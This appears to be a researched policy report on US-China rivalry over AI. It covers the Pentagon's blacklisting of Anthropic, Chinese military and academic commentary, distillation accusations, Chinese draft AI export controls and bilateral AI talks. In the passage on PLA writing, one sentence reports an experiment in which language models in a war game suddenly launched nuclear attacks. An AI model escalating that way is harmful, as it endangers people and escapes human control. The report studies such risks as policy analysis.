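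On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk but gave the Pentagon six months to replace Claude, according to Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* (2026). The formal designation came on March 5. By then OpenAI had announced its own deal for the Pentagon's classified networks. Chatham House's *AI wars* (2026) notes that Washington usually reserves the supply-chain-risk label for Chinese or Russian companies that could compromise American security.

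The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" in August. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by a vote of 2 to 1, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon had enough reason to see continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk. The ruling supports limits on Claude in the military and in contractors' work for the Pentagon, but Anthropic may still appeal.

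### Jiang Bin and *The Terminator*

China's defense ministry commented on March 11, less than a week after the formal designation. A reporter asked spokesperson Jiang Bin about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of AI and about the American military's heavy use of AI against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang objected to unrestricted military use of AI, to using it to violate other countries' sovereignty, to letting it influence war decisions too much, and to giving algorithms power over life and death. He warned that humans could lose control of the technology and that the disaster in the American film *The Terminator* could come true. The ministry published his answer in Chinese and English.

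Headlines abroad featured the film, but most of the rest of Jiang's remarks restated earlier Chinese positions. A December 2021 position paper from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs already said that weapon systems must stay under human control and that people must be able to suspend them at any time. In November 2023 the defense ministry opposed using an advantage in AI to harm other countries' sovereignty and territorial security, and Jiang repeated that language almost word for word.

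The answer is also more careful than the headlines suggest. In it, Jiang called only the film American and did not mention Anthropic. He opposed "unrestricted" use and "excessive" influence, so he did not commit China to keeping AI out of its own command posts. China's April 2025 submission to the United Nations, also from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is more explicit. It asks major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI but accepts that they will strengthen their "legitimate defense capabilities", and each government can decide for itself what is legitimate.

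The English and Chinese versions both say that humans must have the leading role in military AI, but only the English adds that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) put that promise in its first sentence. Its absence from the Chinese version probably means little, because the ministry had made the same promise in Chinese in 2023.

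### Private restraint or state pressure

Chinese writers could have told Anthropic's refusal as a hopeful story, in which an American company shares China's stated worries about killer robots and accepts a loss to act on them. There is a little of this in *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* (Yang, 2026), a *China Daily* article from two days before Jiang Bin's statement. Yang called the company's stance "principled" and reported that Claude had risen to the top of Apple's App Store. Sun Chenghao, a specialist on the United States at Tsinghua University, told Yang that many users care about safety limits and object to unlimited military use, but not to all defense work.

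But Sun and the other scholar in the article, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan, focused mainly on what the government had done. Sun thought punishing a company for its safety rules would teach the rest of the industry to put contracts first. Jiang said companies would have to choose between ethics and sanctions. Jiang also said the line between commercial and military technology could blur until security reviews became purely cosmetic, much the same complaint that American officials have long made about Chinese companies.

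Jiang Tianjiao also objected on technical grounds that models like Claude are not predictable or robust enough for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and that a mistake on the battlefield could kill people and escalate a conflict. That argument applies to any army, including China's. *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Jiang, 2026), a short English summary on Fudan's website, keeps this objection and the warning about an arms race but omits the point about pressure on companies.

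Both scholars wanted international rules. Jiang Tianjiao called for agreement on red lines at the United Nations and regular communication between the major powers. Sun doubted, as Su and Jia had, that old methods of arms control would suit AI, and added that commercial and military secrecy would hinder inspections. He preferred graded, verifiable rules, starting with human control over the most dangerous lethal uses.

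Three months later Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance published a longer analysis by Zhang Aoran, *Drawing the Line* (2026). On May 1 the Pentagon had announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The Pentagon said that having several suppliers would keep it from depending on one. *Drawing the Line* points out that this arrangement also weakens each supplier's rules, because the Pentagon can turn to the others if one refuses.

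Google's contract shows how little such rules may bind the Pentagon. According to press reports, the contract says the military should not use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. It also allows "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no power to veto lawful operations. Zhang Aoran concludes that such limits can become soft principles, especially on secret networks that outsiders cannot observe.

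Zhang Aoran only partly sides with Anthropic. If companies could restrict how the military used their models, unelected people would be making some of the country's security decisions. If the law were the only limit on the government, company promises and public oversight would both lose force. Zhang Aoran prefers public rules that neither side can rewrite alone, backed by detailed records of which model the military used, what the model recommended and who approved the result.

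The analysis also discusses the February 28 explosion at a school in Minab, Iran, which killed at least 165 people and was very likely caused by American forces. Although Maven, by then a Palantir system, helped those forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, Zhang Aoran does not blame AI for the explosion, because no public evidence connects the two.

These writers mostly treat the dispute as state pressure. They respect the company's refusal but do not expect it to restrain the military. None asks whether a Chinese company could turn down the People's Liberation Army (PLA), let alone sue it. They wrote before August, when an American judge ruled partly in Anthropic's favor. That ruling suggests the pressure had some legal limits, even though the Pentagon won the second case.

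### Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao on strategic stability

Jiang Tianjiao's warning about an arms race came from earlier academic work. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) asked whether military AI makes nuclear war more likely in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of AI in American armaments on strategic stability between China and the United States"). They took two definitions from nuclear theory. Crisis stability is high when neither side would gain much by striking first with nuclear weapons. Arms race stability is high when one side can improve its forces without provoking the other to do the same.

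China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on having enough missiles left after an American attack to hit back. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao think AI could help the United States find China's mobile launchers and submarines by sorting through huge amounts of data from satellites, drones and other sensors. They think it could also make the weapons that attack those targets faster and more accurate, and improve American defenses against any missiles that survived. Washington would be more tempted to strike first if it expected less retaliation.

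They also describe how a crisis could escalate by mistake. American policy requires a human to confirm any nuclear launch, but they doubt that this human would really decide. Researchers working with the US military have tried to cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds, and people tend to trust machines too readily. Israeli soldiers who used Lavender, an AI system that picked targets in Gaza, said they did little except approve its choices. The machine may also be wrong, for several reasons:

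- It has very little data on nuclear crises to learn from.
- It may be unable to tell a conventional attack from a nuclear one when the same bases serve both kinds of forces.
- An enemy can feed it false radar signals or other misleading data.
- Its American designers may have built in the assumption that China is hostile.

Some of their evidence is thin. For example, they count a drone that refuels Navy fighters as support for nuclear attack, although American aircraft carriers have not carried nuclear weapons since the early 1990s. The basic argument does not depend on such examples, because a country with a small arsenal has good reason to worry about anything that makes its missiles easier to find.

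The arms race follows from the same fear. China responds with missiles that are harder to find or intercept and with ways to disrupt American surveillance and command. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao think private companies make the race worse by adding parties to any agreement and spreading the technology as prices fall. The companies that Zhang and Lu recommend as military partners are therefore an obstacle to arms control. Ding and Jiang also expect inspection to be difficult, and a government that cannot tell what its rival has tends to prepare for the worst.

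Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao advise China to improve its own military AI, with better chips, algorithms, early warning and command systems, so that it can defend itself if necessary. They also advise it to lead the effort to write international rules, partly to restrain the American pursuit of absolute superiority. They suggest that China and the United States could promise to test AI weapons strictly, give notice of sensitive military operations, improve crisis hotlines and refrain from attacking the AI in each other's nuclear systems. These promises would build on the commitment to human control of nuclear weapons that the two presidents made in 2024.

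A negotiator could defend this combination, because a country with little to give up is in a weak position to bargain. But Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao judge the two countries' systems differently. They say better Chinese early warning would make a crisis safer by giving leaders more time to think, yet they count better American early warning among the defenses that make an American first strike more likely. They also present China's buildup as forced by American behavior, without considering that the Pentagon could say the same about its own buildup. Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024) had similarly predicted in the same journal that American military AI would push other countries to follow, and had advised China to prepare.

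### What the PLA wants from AI

China's work on military AI predates the American deals. *“AI weapons” in Chinese military innovation* (Kania, 2020) described significant Chinese investment in robotics, drone swarms and other uses of AI nearly four years before OpenAI changed its policy. The PLA calls its goal "intelligentized" warfare (智能化战争), in which AI is built into sensors, command systems and weapons.

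In January 2025 *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper, published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), which considered what would happen to war if machines became as intelligent as people. Rong and Hu both taught at the PLA's National Defense University, and Hu Xiaofeng had designed the PLA's first large computer system for war games. They feared that powerful AI would favor the attacker so strongly that striking first would become the best defense, much as Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao argued that year. They cited an experiment in which language models playing a war game suddenly launched nuclear attacks, and asked whether people could control something more intelligent than themselves.

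Rong and Hu still wanted the PLA to "boldly embrace" the technology, but with care. They concluded that the first priorities were learning to work with AI and guarding against an enemy's surprise attack with it. They seem to find the technology frightening but think China cannot leave it to others. Their article appeared in a discussion column, so it is good evidence of what senior military teachers could say in print but not of an official plan.

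Recent PLA writing is more practical. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, found growing interest in AI for real-time awareness of the battlefield, probably in part because of the American campaign in Iran. Several PLA articles expressed hope that AI would speed up the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a concept from the American Air Force colonel John Boyd, so that Chinese commanders could move before the enemy. Other articles warned that repeated errors could destroy trust in AI and weaken a commander's authority, and insisted on human control.

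Morris and colleagues are only partly right to call the defense ministry's criticism of the United States hypocritical. Jiang Bin did not say that armies should do without AI, and the PLA's own writers repeat his point about human control. The charge is fairer on speed, because Jiang Bin objected to AI having too much influence on decisions in war, while PLA writers want it to help commanders decide faster than the enemy. As Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao explained, human approval can become a formality when there are only seconds to give it.

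The tone of these texts depends a good deal on the intended readers. Shi and Yang wrote in English for foreigners and condemned the American deals without suggesting that China copy anything. Writers addressing officers and policy specialists in Chinese mostly recommend building similar abilities. Zhang and Lu admire the American use of companies, and Rong and Hu want the PLA to adopt AI despite the dangers. Sun Bolin (2026), writing in an engineering journal, praises AI as a pillar of a stronger military. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao condemn the American approach and also recommend imitating it. The *Global Times* article on Palantir is an exception, since it attacked the revolving door in Chinese for a mass audience.

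It is harder to show that the PLA has copied American procurement. Zhang Aoran cites a CSET study of 2,857 AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms conglomerates and research institutes were still important suppliers, but companies from outside the traditional defense industry had a growing role. This looks like what Zhang and Lu recommended, but many of the contracts predate their article, and China had adopted military-civil fusion for the same purpose years earlier.

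## Disputes over access to AI models, 2025 to 2026

While American AI companies were moving closer to the Pentagon, some of them were shutting out Chinese customers. American controls had concentrated on chips partly because customs officers can stop a physical object. But anyone with an internet connection can use a model that runs on its maker's servers and collect its answers to train another model. Americans began trying to keep Chinese users from doing either. In October 2026 the Chinese government responded to the same problem with a draft list of Chinese AI technology that companies could not freely send abroad.

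### Who may use American models

Anthropic had never offered Claude in China, but Chinese companies could reach it through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic closed that route by refusing any customer more than half owned by companies from China or other countries it does not serve. It argued that Chinese law could force such customers to share data with the intelligence services, and that the customers might use Claude for military work or to train rival models. About three weeks later BIS adopted a similar ownership test for its blacklists.

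Chinese competitors treated the exclusion as a sales opportunity. Within days, the Beijing company Zhipu offered Claude's customers free use of its own model and help switching. At least one researcher also left Anthropic partly because of the exclusion. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who had worked on Claude, wrote that October that the company's hostile statements about China accounted for about 40 percent of the decision to leave.

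In *"中国AI禁令"是怎么回事* (2026) ("What the 'Chinese AI ban' is about"), Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, later criticized the strategy behind the exclusion. The account, which had attacked the H20 in 2025, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a small circle of democracies to control the AI supply chain, attract more members and isolate their rivals. This is a fair summary of a proposal in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

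In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, and the partners it named were American. Anthropic restricted access because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The selected organizations could use it to repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

Yuyuan Tantian does not mention Mythos but rejects the reasoning behind such a release, which it describes as the belief that AI is safe only in a few hands. It argues that training a leading model may take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for dangers takes far fewer, and open weights let researchers everywhere do that testing. The argument holds for models that outsiders can get, but it does not address Anthropic's worry that attackers would get the model too.

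Commey (2026) formalizes the disagreement in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, arguing that withholding a model delays only those who cannot get something similar elsewhere, whether by theft, by training on its answers or by using a foreign model. If a group finds a substitute at an average rate of λ per year, and later access is discounted at a rate of ρ, the value of the group's time with the capability is λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)), which rises with λ. Withholding therefore gives skilled attackers more time with the capability than ordinary defenders if the attackers find substitutes faster. In Commey's baseline, attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders about 1.43.

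Those figures are assumptions, not measurements, and Commey does not conclude that companies should publish everything. Open release also helps amateurs who would never have found a substitute, and nobody can reverse it. Giving selected defenders early access, as with Mythos Preview, helps only if they finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the general release. The argument about concentration therefore depends on how fast defenders and attackers move, which neither Anthropic nor Yuyuan Tantian has shown.

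In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). The News International's *US lifts export ban on Anthropic's powerful Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) instead describes an order to suspend public access, which lasted more than two weeks. Both accounts could be right if Anthropic had no reliable way to tell foreigners from Americans. The department lifted the limits on June 30 after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

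This restriction was much broader than Anthropic's because it covered citizens of allied countries, but MOFCOM did not mention it in its main statements on American AI policy that July and October. Yuyuan Tantian also omits it from a comparison of American and Chinese controls, though it would have been a convenient example. Perhaps Chinese officials saw little to complain about because Anthropic had already excluded Chinese customers. The episode may still have influenced them. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, closed-door talks about limiting foreign access to Chinese models began that same month, though the timing alone cannot show that one caused the other.

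### The distillation accusations

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This can save much of the trial and error that went into the stronger model, but the developer does not get that model's weights and still needs a capable model to start from and the chips to train it.

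In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. This was the first prominent accusation of its kind, but OpenAI did not publish the evidence. DeepSeek told the reviewers of a paper on R1, which *Nature* published that September, that it had not deliberately trained the model on OpenAI's answers. It acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained those answers.

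In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In April the White House science office made a similar accusation, saying that foreign groups, mainly Chinese, were distilling American models on an industrial scale.

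Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic competes with the three companies it accused. But the accusation is specific enough for those companies to rebut with their own records. The number of exchanges also varies too much between the companies to support one conclusion about Chinese AI. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill R1 into six smaller models, which became much better at reasoning. An exchange with Claude is not quite equivalent to a training example, but the comparison suggests that 13 million exchanges could have helped MiniMax a great deal, while 150,000 could explain only a small part of what DeepSeek achieved.

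### MOFCOM's reply of July 27, 2026

By late July, senior American officials were publicly calling for investigations of Chinese AI companies, with possible sanctions for intellectual property theft. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on July 27 that the accusations had no factual or legal basis. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the reply at length and includes no direct denial by the ministry that the companies distilled American models.

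MOFCOM has a reasonable legal case. American copyright protects only work by human authors, so a model's answers may belong to nobody. A company that sells those answers to the public would also have trouble calling them trade secrets. Anthropic's complaint about fraudulent accounts is stronger, but using such accounts resembles breach of contract or fraud more than theft of intellectual property.

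The ministry said that Washington had ignored how close together Chinese and American models were released, but it named no models and gave no dates. A short gap is evidence against distillation only if distillation takes a long time. A developer can start collecting a model's answers on the day it is released, as Anthropic says MiniMax did, and can also learn from the previous version. The argument is stronger for R1. DeepSeek released a preview of it about ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and OpenAI hid that model's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not have copied the reasoning from its answers.

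MOFCOM also said that some Chinese models had reached leading levels, and mentioned front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see). A model is unlikely to have learned a skill entirely from another model that is worse at it, so a real lead would be good evidence of original work on that skill, though it would not show how the model had learned its other skills.

In its reply, MOFCOM also claimed that many American companies distill Chinese models. It introduced the claim with "it is understood" and gave no examples, but Bloomberg had reported in December 2025 that Meta was distilling several other companies' models, including Alibaba's Qwen, to train its next model. Alibaba publishes many versions of Qwen under licenses that allow this, and DeepSeek's license for R1 expressly permits distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to distill their models to build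 competitors. MOFCOM's claim therefore supports the point that distillation is ordinary, but it does not excuse distilling models through fraudulent accounts.

The ministry then cited support from American companies. Nearly 200 startups had asked Washington not to cut off Chinese open-source models, and some large multinationals had called distillation a common technique. The startups benefit from free models, and their request does not address how Chinese companies made them.

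"AI hegemony" is harder to test, because MOFCOM did not define it. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reports that the ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, which is at least a claim about how Washington treats American companies that do the same thing. MOFCOM could have cited copyright as evidence. American AI companies trained their models on huge amounts of other people's writing without asking, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. But the ministry did not mention this, and the settlement also suggests that American law can be enforced against American companies. On the same day, the ministry objected to a new 12.5 percent American tariff, so the wider trade dispute may have influenced its language.

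While MOFCOM was quoting Americans who wanted Chinese open models, it was also asking Chinese companies how to limit the transfer of advanced AI abroad. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report of July 21 that the ministry had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu.

When a reporter raised the copying charge in September, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to "high-level self-reliance" as well as openness and cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Spokesperson dismisses accusations that Chinese AI firms "copy" U.S. technologies* (2026). She also said that the two countries should cooperate more on AI. Self-reliance was already a policy goal, and Beijing now also used it as a defense against the American accusation. The accusation thus gave Beijing another reason to praise the policy, without requiring it to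 give up on cooperation.

### The DeepSeek order and the October sanctions

ABC News reported that the sanctions Washington announced on October 19 concerned the documents Linwei Ding took from Google, not distillation. The sanctions therefore did not carry out the July threat.

The next day the Department of Homeland Security published an order requiring federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they had. MOFCOM described it as a ban on AI from Chinese companies, but IANS's *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) mentions only DeepSeek. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) adds that the order covers other companies' products if they were developed with DeepSeek's technology. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order doesn't cover national security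 systems. Its legal basis is a 2018 law on supply-chain security, which the Pentagon also used as one of its two grounds for blacklisting Anthropic.

The order is dated July 24, so Washington had decided to remove DeepSeek from its civilian agencies three days before MOFCOM's reply on distillation. Washington did not announce the decision for almost three months.

MOFCOM responded to the agency ban and the sanctions in a single statement on October 21. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), the ministry accused Washington of overstretching national security with the ban, but called the sanctions "malicious" and denied that Chinese progress depended on stolen secrets. The complaint about the ban is fairly weak, because governments often decide on security grounds what their own offices may buy, and China had barred operators of critical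 infrastructure from buying Micron's chips in 2023.

MOFCOM ended the statement with a request to "make good use" of the two countries' official dialogue on AI, followed by a promise of "all necessary measures." MOFCOM gave up nothing by asking for talks, and the July reply had contained a similar but vaguer request. Still, MOFCOM did not make the talks conditional on Washington first withdrawing the ban or the sanctions, though it could easily have done so.

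### The draft export catalogue

China made its largest move on access to models on October 16, three days before the American sanctions. MOFCOM (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 involve AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The draft would ban exports of 14 and require a license to export the other 26.

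Its rules for AI models depend first on their training data. Companies could not export models trained on China's "core data", a legal term for data that bears on national security and other vital state interests. Models trained on "important data", the next category down, would need a license. So would the core technology of any large model that meets one of three conditions, which Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* ("No escape: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world"), lists:

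- Its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, another name for weights.
- Its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

By Rong Zhihui's count, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but would qualify through its ranking. The draft does not name any model.

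The draft sets separate thresholds for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. One covers systems that coordinate 60 or more agents at once, if the agents agree at least 85 percent of the time and take no more than twice as long as a single agent. The draft would ban exports of high-performance agents designed for defense, critical infrastructure or core government work, and of technology that uses AI to generate and vary malicious code. It would also restrict AI tools for finding software flaws, the capability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions further limits on the design of some AI chips and memory.

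MOFCOM took care to explain what it would not restrict. The table draws on its answers in Xinhua and on AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

| What a Chinese company does with a restricted model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through an app, a website or other software | No license |
| Puts a small version on a customer's device | No license |
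| Publishes the weights | Automatic license |
| Installs it on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic license possible |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's computers | License |

The catalogue was still a draft when the ministries stopped taking comments on November 15. MOFCOM had taken more than six months to finalize the previous revision, which it proposed in January 2025, so a final version by early December would have been unusually fast.

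One part took effect immediately, and since October 16 companies have had to register with MOFCOM before selling any of the 40 technologies to foreigners, licensing it for use abroad, or letting its owner come under foreign control. The requirement also covers deals that had begun but not closed, and it lasts until the final catalogue takes effect.

### Retaliation, imitation or safety

Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the draft could be seen as a response to Western restrictions on key technologies. The dates do not support reading it as a response to the sanctions or the DeepSeek order, because it appeared before both, and Yuyuan Tantian says officials began preparing it in the first half of 2026. It could still be a response to years of chip controls. MOFCOM said the draft was not aimed at any country. However, the rare-earth rules of 2025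 did not name the United States either, and Cui Fan, the trade scholar who advises the ministry, had described them as a reply in kind.

Cui gave a different reason this time, telling Global Times that the catalogue would help prevent Chinese technology from being "cherry-picked" by others. The most likely example is Manus, a popular AI agent from a Chinese startup that moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in mid-2025. Meta agreed that December to buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Within two weeks Chinese ministries were investigating, and in April 2026 they ordered the parties to undo the deal. Rong Zhihui thinks the case did much to shape the new controls. The registration rule fits this account, since it applies when a technology's owner comes under foreign control.

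There was a precedent in August 2020, when MOFCOM added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue while the Trump administration was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok. The change gave Beijing a say in any sale, and American pressure explains its timing. In the Manus case, Washington was not forcing a sale, and Beijing was stopping a company from leaving with what it had built.

China's proposed export controls appear to imitate an American rule. MOFCOM said that it had consulted international practice, according to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) ("Two ministries propose to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies"). Like the Chinese proposal, President Biden's diffusion rule of January 2025 used 10²⁶ calculations as the point at which a model's weights needed a license, and exempted published weights. The Chinese drafters are unlikely to have arrived at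 the same number independently, though they added the parameter count and the world ranking. Washington had given up enforcing the diffusion rule in May 2025.

Yuyuan Tantian insists that Washington sorts countries into friends and rivals while Beijing applies objective technical standards to everyone. This is partly true, but the article also reports that the draft promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed in 2025. This preference depends on membership, although it is much milder than the American country groups.

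MOFCOM gave safety as its first reason for the controls. Its spokesperson warned that non-state actors or malicious groups could endanger national security if they obtained technology for generating malicious code with AI, and said the controls would ensure that AI "remains under human control". This reason is believable for malicious code and software flaws. Xinhua also quotes the spokesperson as calling for talks with other countries on the spread of AI and the risk of losing control of it.

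Safety does not explain most of the rest of the draft. The draft does not restrict foreigners from using a dangerous model through an app, though they can misuse it without having the weights. It gives automatic licenses to open releases, which nobody can reverse, but requires an ordinary license to install a model for one foreign customer. A government mainly worried about misuse would do roughly the opposite. The draft also covers solar cells and chip designs, which have little to do with human control of AI. Together, these rules make more sense as a way to keep ownership of valuable technology in China while letting Chinese companies sell their services abroad.

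MOFCOM also defends the revision as routine. JETRO (2025), in *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正* ("Revision of the catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports"), counts the July 2025 revision as the fourth since the catalogue first appeared in 2001. Three of the four came in 2020 or later, so Beijing now revises the catalogue much more often than it used to.

### What the draft means for open-weight models

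China's leading AI companies have won users abroad largely by publishing open-weight models. Closed-door talks in summer 2026 put that practice in some doubt. According to Gradient Flow, officials and companies discussed options ranging from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Gradient Flow advised developers who relied on Chinese models to have a backup.

The October draft was near the mild end of that range. It does not apply to models that companies have already published, and Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) ("China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power") confirms that future open releases would qualify for automatic licenses. Within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing, according to Yuyuan Tantian. Companies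 with closed models benefit less from the exemptions. Baidu could still sell access to ERNIE 5.0 over the internet, but would need permission to install it for a foreign bank that wanted to keep its data on its own machines.

Chinese companies had been able to publish a large model without asking MOFCOM. Under the draft, they would need a license, even if it were granted automatically, so the ministry would learn about each release in advance and could tighten the rule without creating a new system. Some thresholds also leave room for discretion. The draft's top-ten test depends on who does the ranking, and a model could lose its restricted status simply because foreign competitors overtook it. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, lawyers who took part in the discussions before publication, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies now mostly wanted clearer instructions.

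Beijing has good reasons not to use this power soon. Open models give Chinese companies influence over foreign developers who might otherwise build everything on American systems, and MOFCOM cited demand from American startups in arguing against sanctions. A ban on new releases would also support those in Washington who say the supply of Chinese technology is unreliable.

For now, American rules may limit these models more than Chinese rules do. An American software company can legally download DeepSeek's weights and run them on its own servers without sending DeepSeek any data. But the Homeland Security order covers products developed with DeepSeek's technology, so a company that hopes to sell to civilian agencies has a strong reason to choose another model.

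## Official talks on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments' official dialogue on AI was less than a month old when MOFCOM asked Washington in October 2026 to make good use of it. An earlier dialogue lapsed after a single meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. Between the two dialogues, China published its own plans for governing AI worldwide, with the United Nations at the center, and the Trump administration rejected global rules altogether.

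### The 2023 initiative and Bletchley

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing on October 18, 2023, a day after BIS issued its second major chip rule. Officials must have drafted the initiative before they saw that rule, but they already had a year of chip controls to object to. The initiative opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and the use of technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt supply chains.

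The rest of the initiative asks governments to test AI systems and grade them by risk, keep them under human control, give developing countries a bigger say, and discuss a new international body within the UN. An American official could have accepted most of these requests but not the initiative's passages on monopolies and coercion, which plainly described American policy.

Two weeks later Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and invited China despite objections from some British politicians. China, represented by Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, signed the summit's declaration along with the United States and more than two dozen other governments. The declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day a smaller group of governments agreed with leading AI companies on testing models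 before release. China did not attend that session or join the agreement.

In mid-November Biden and Xi met in California and agreed that their governments should talk directly about the risks of advanced AI.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The talks took place on May 14, 2024. The American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. The United States had said beforehand that it would not negotiate over its technology restrictions.

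The two governments issued no joint text, and each published its own account. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called it "in-depth, professional and constructive" but said they had stated a stern position on American "restrictions and suppression" in AI. Officials discussed a second round that August, but it did not take place before Biden left office.

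The two governments cooperated more easily at the UN, where neither had to give anything up. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a nonbinding American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, with China among the co-sponsors. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution, also nonbinding, on helping poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure, which the United States co-sponsored.

The most specific result of the Biden years came on November 16, 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* called it the first such agreement between the two countries and noted that it followed months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks. The agreement required no change in American policy, which already required a human decision, and it provided for no inspections.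 It also set no limit on how much AI may shape the information that reaches the human, an objection Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao later made to American policy.

### The gap after Geneva

The change of American government explains much of the long pause. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement and the United States refused. Vice President JD Vance warned other countries there against heavy regulation and against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

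Three days after the plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered there. China also published an action plan that covered safety standards, open-source sharing and help for developing countries. When Xi met Trump in South Korea that October, the Chinese account listed AI among the promising fields for cooperation, along with fighting telecom fraud and infectious disease.

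These offers show that Beijing had not given up on discussing AI with Washington. They are weaker evidence that it wanted talks like those the Biden administration had sought, in which technical experts would compare dangers and precautions. Most of China's proposals were for large international bodies, where it could expect many developing countries to support it.

### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

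Technical talks also need organizations to conduct them. Britain, the United States and several other countries set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, after the Bletchley summit. In 2024 they formed an international network, which China did not join.

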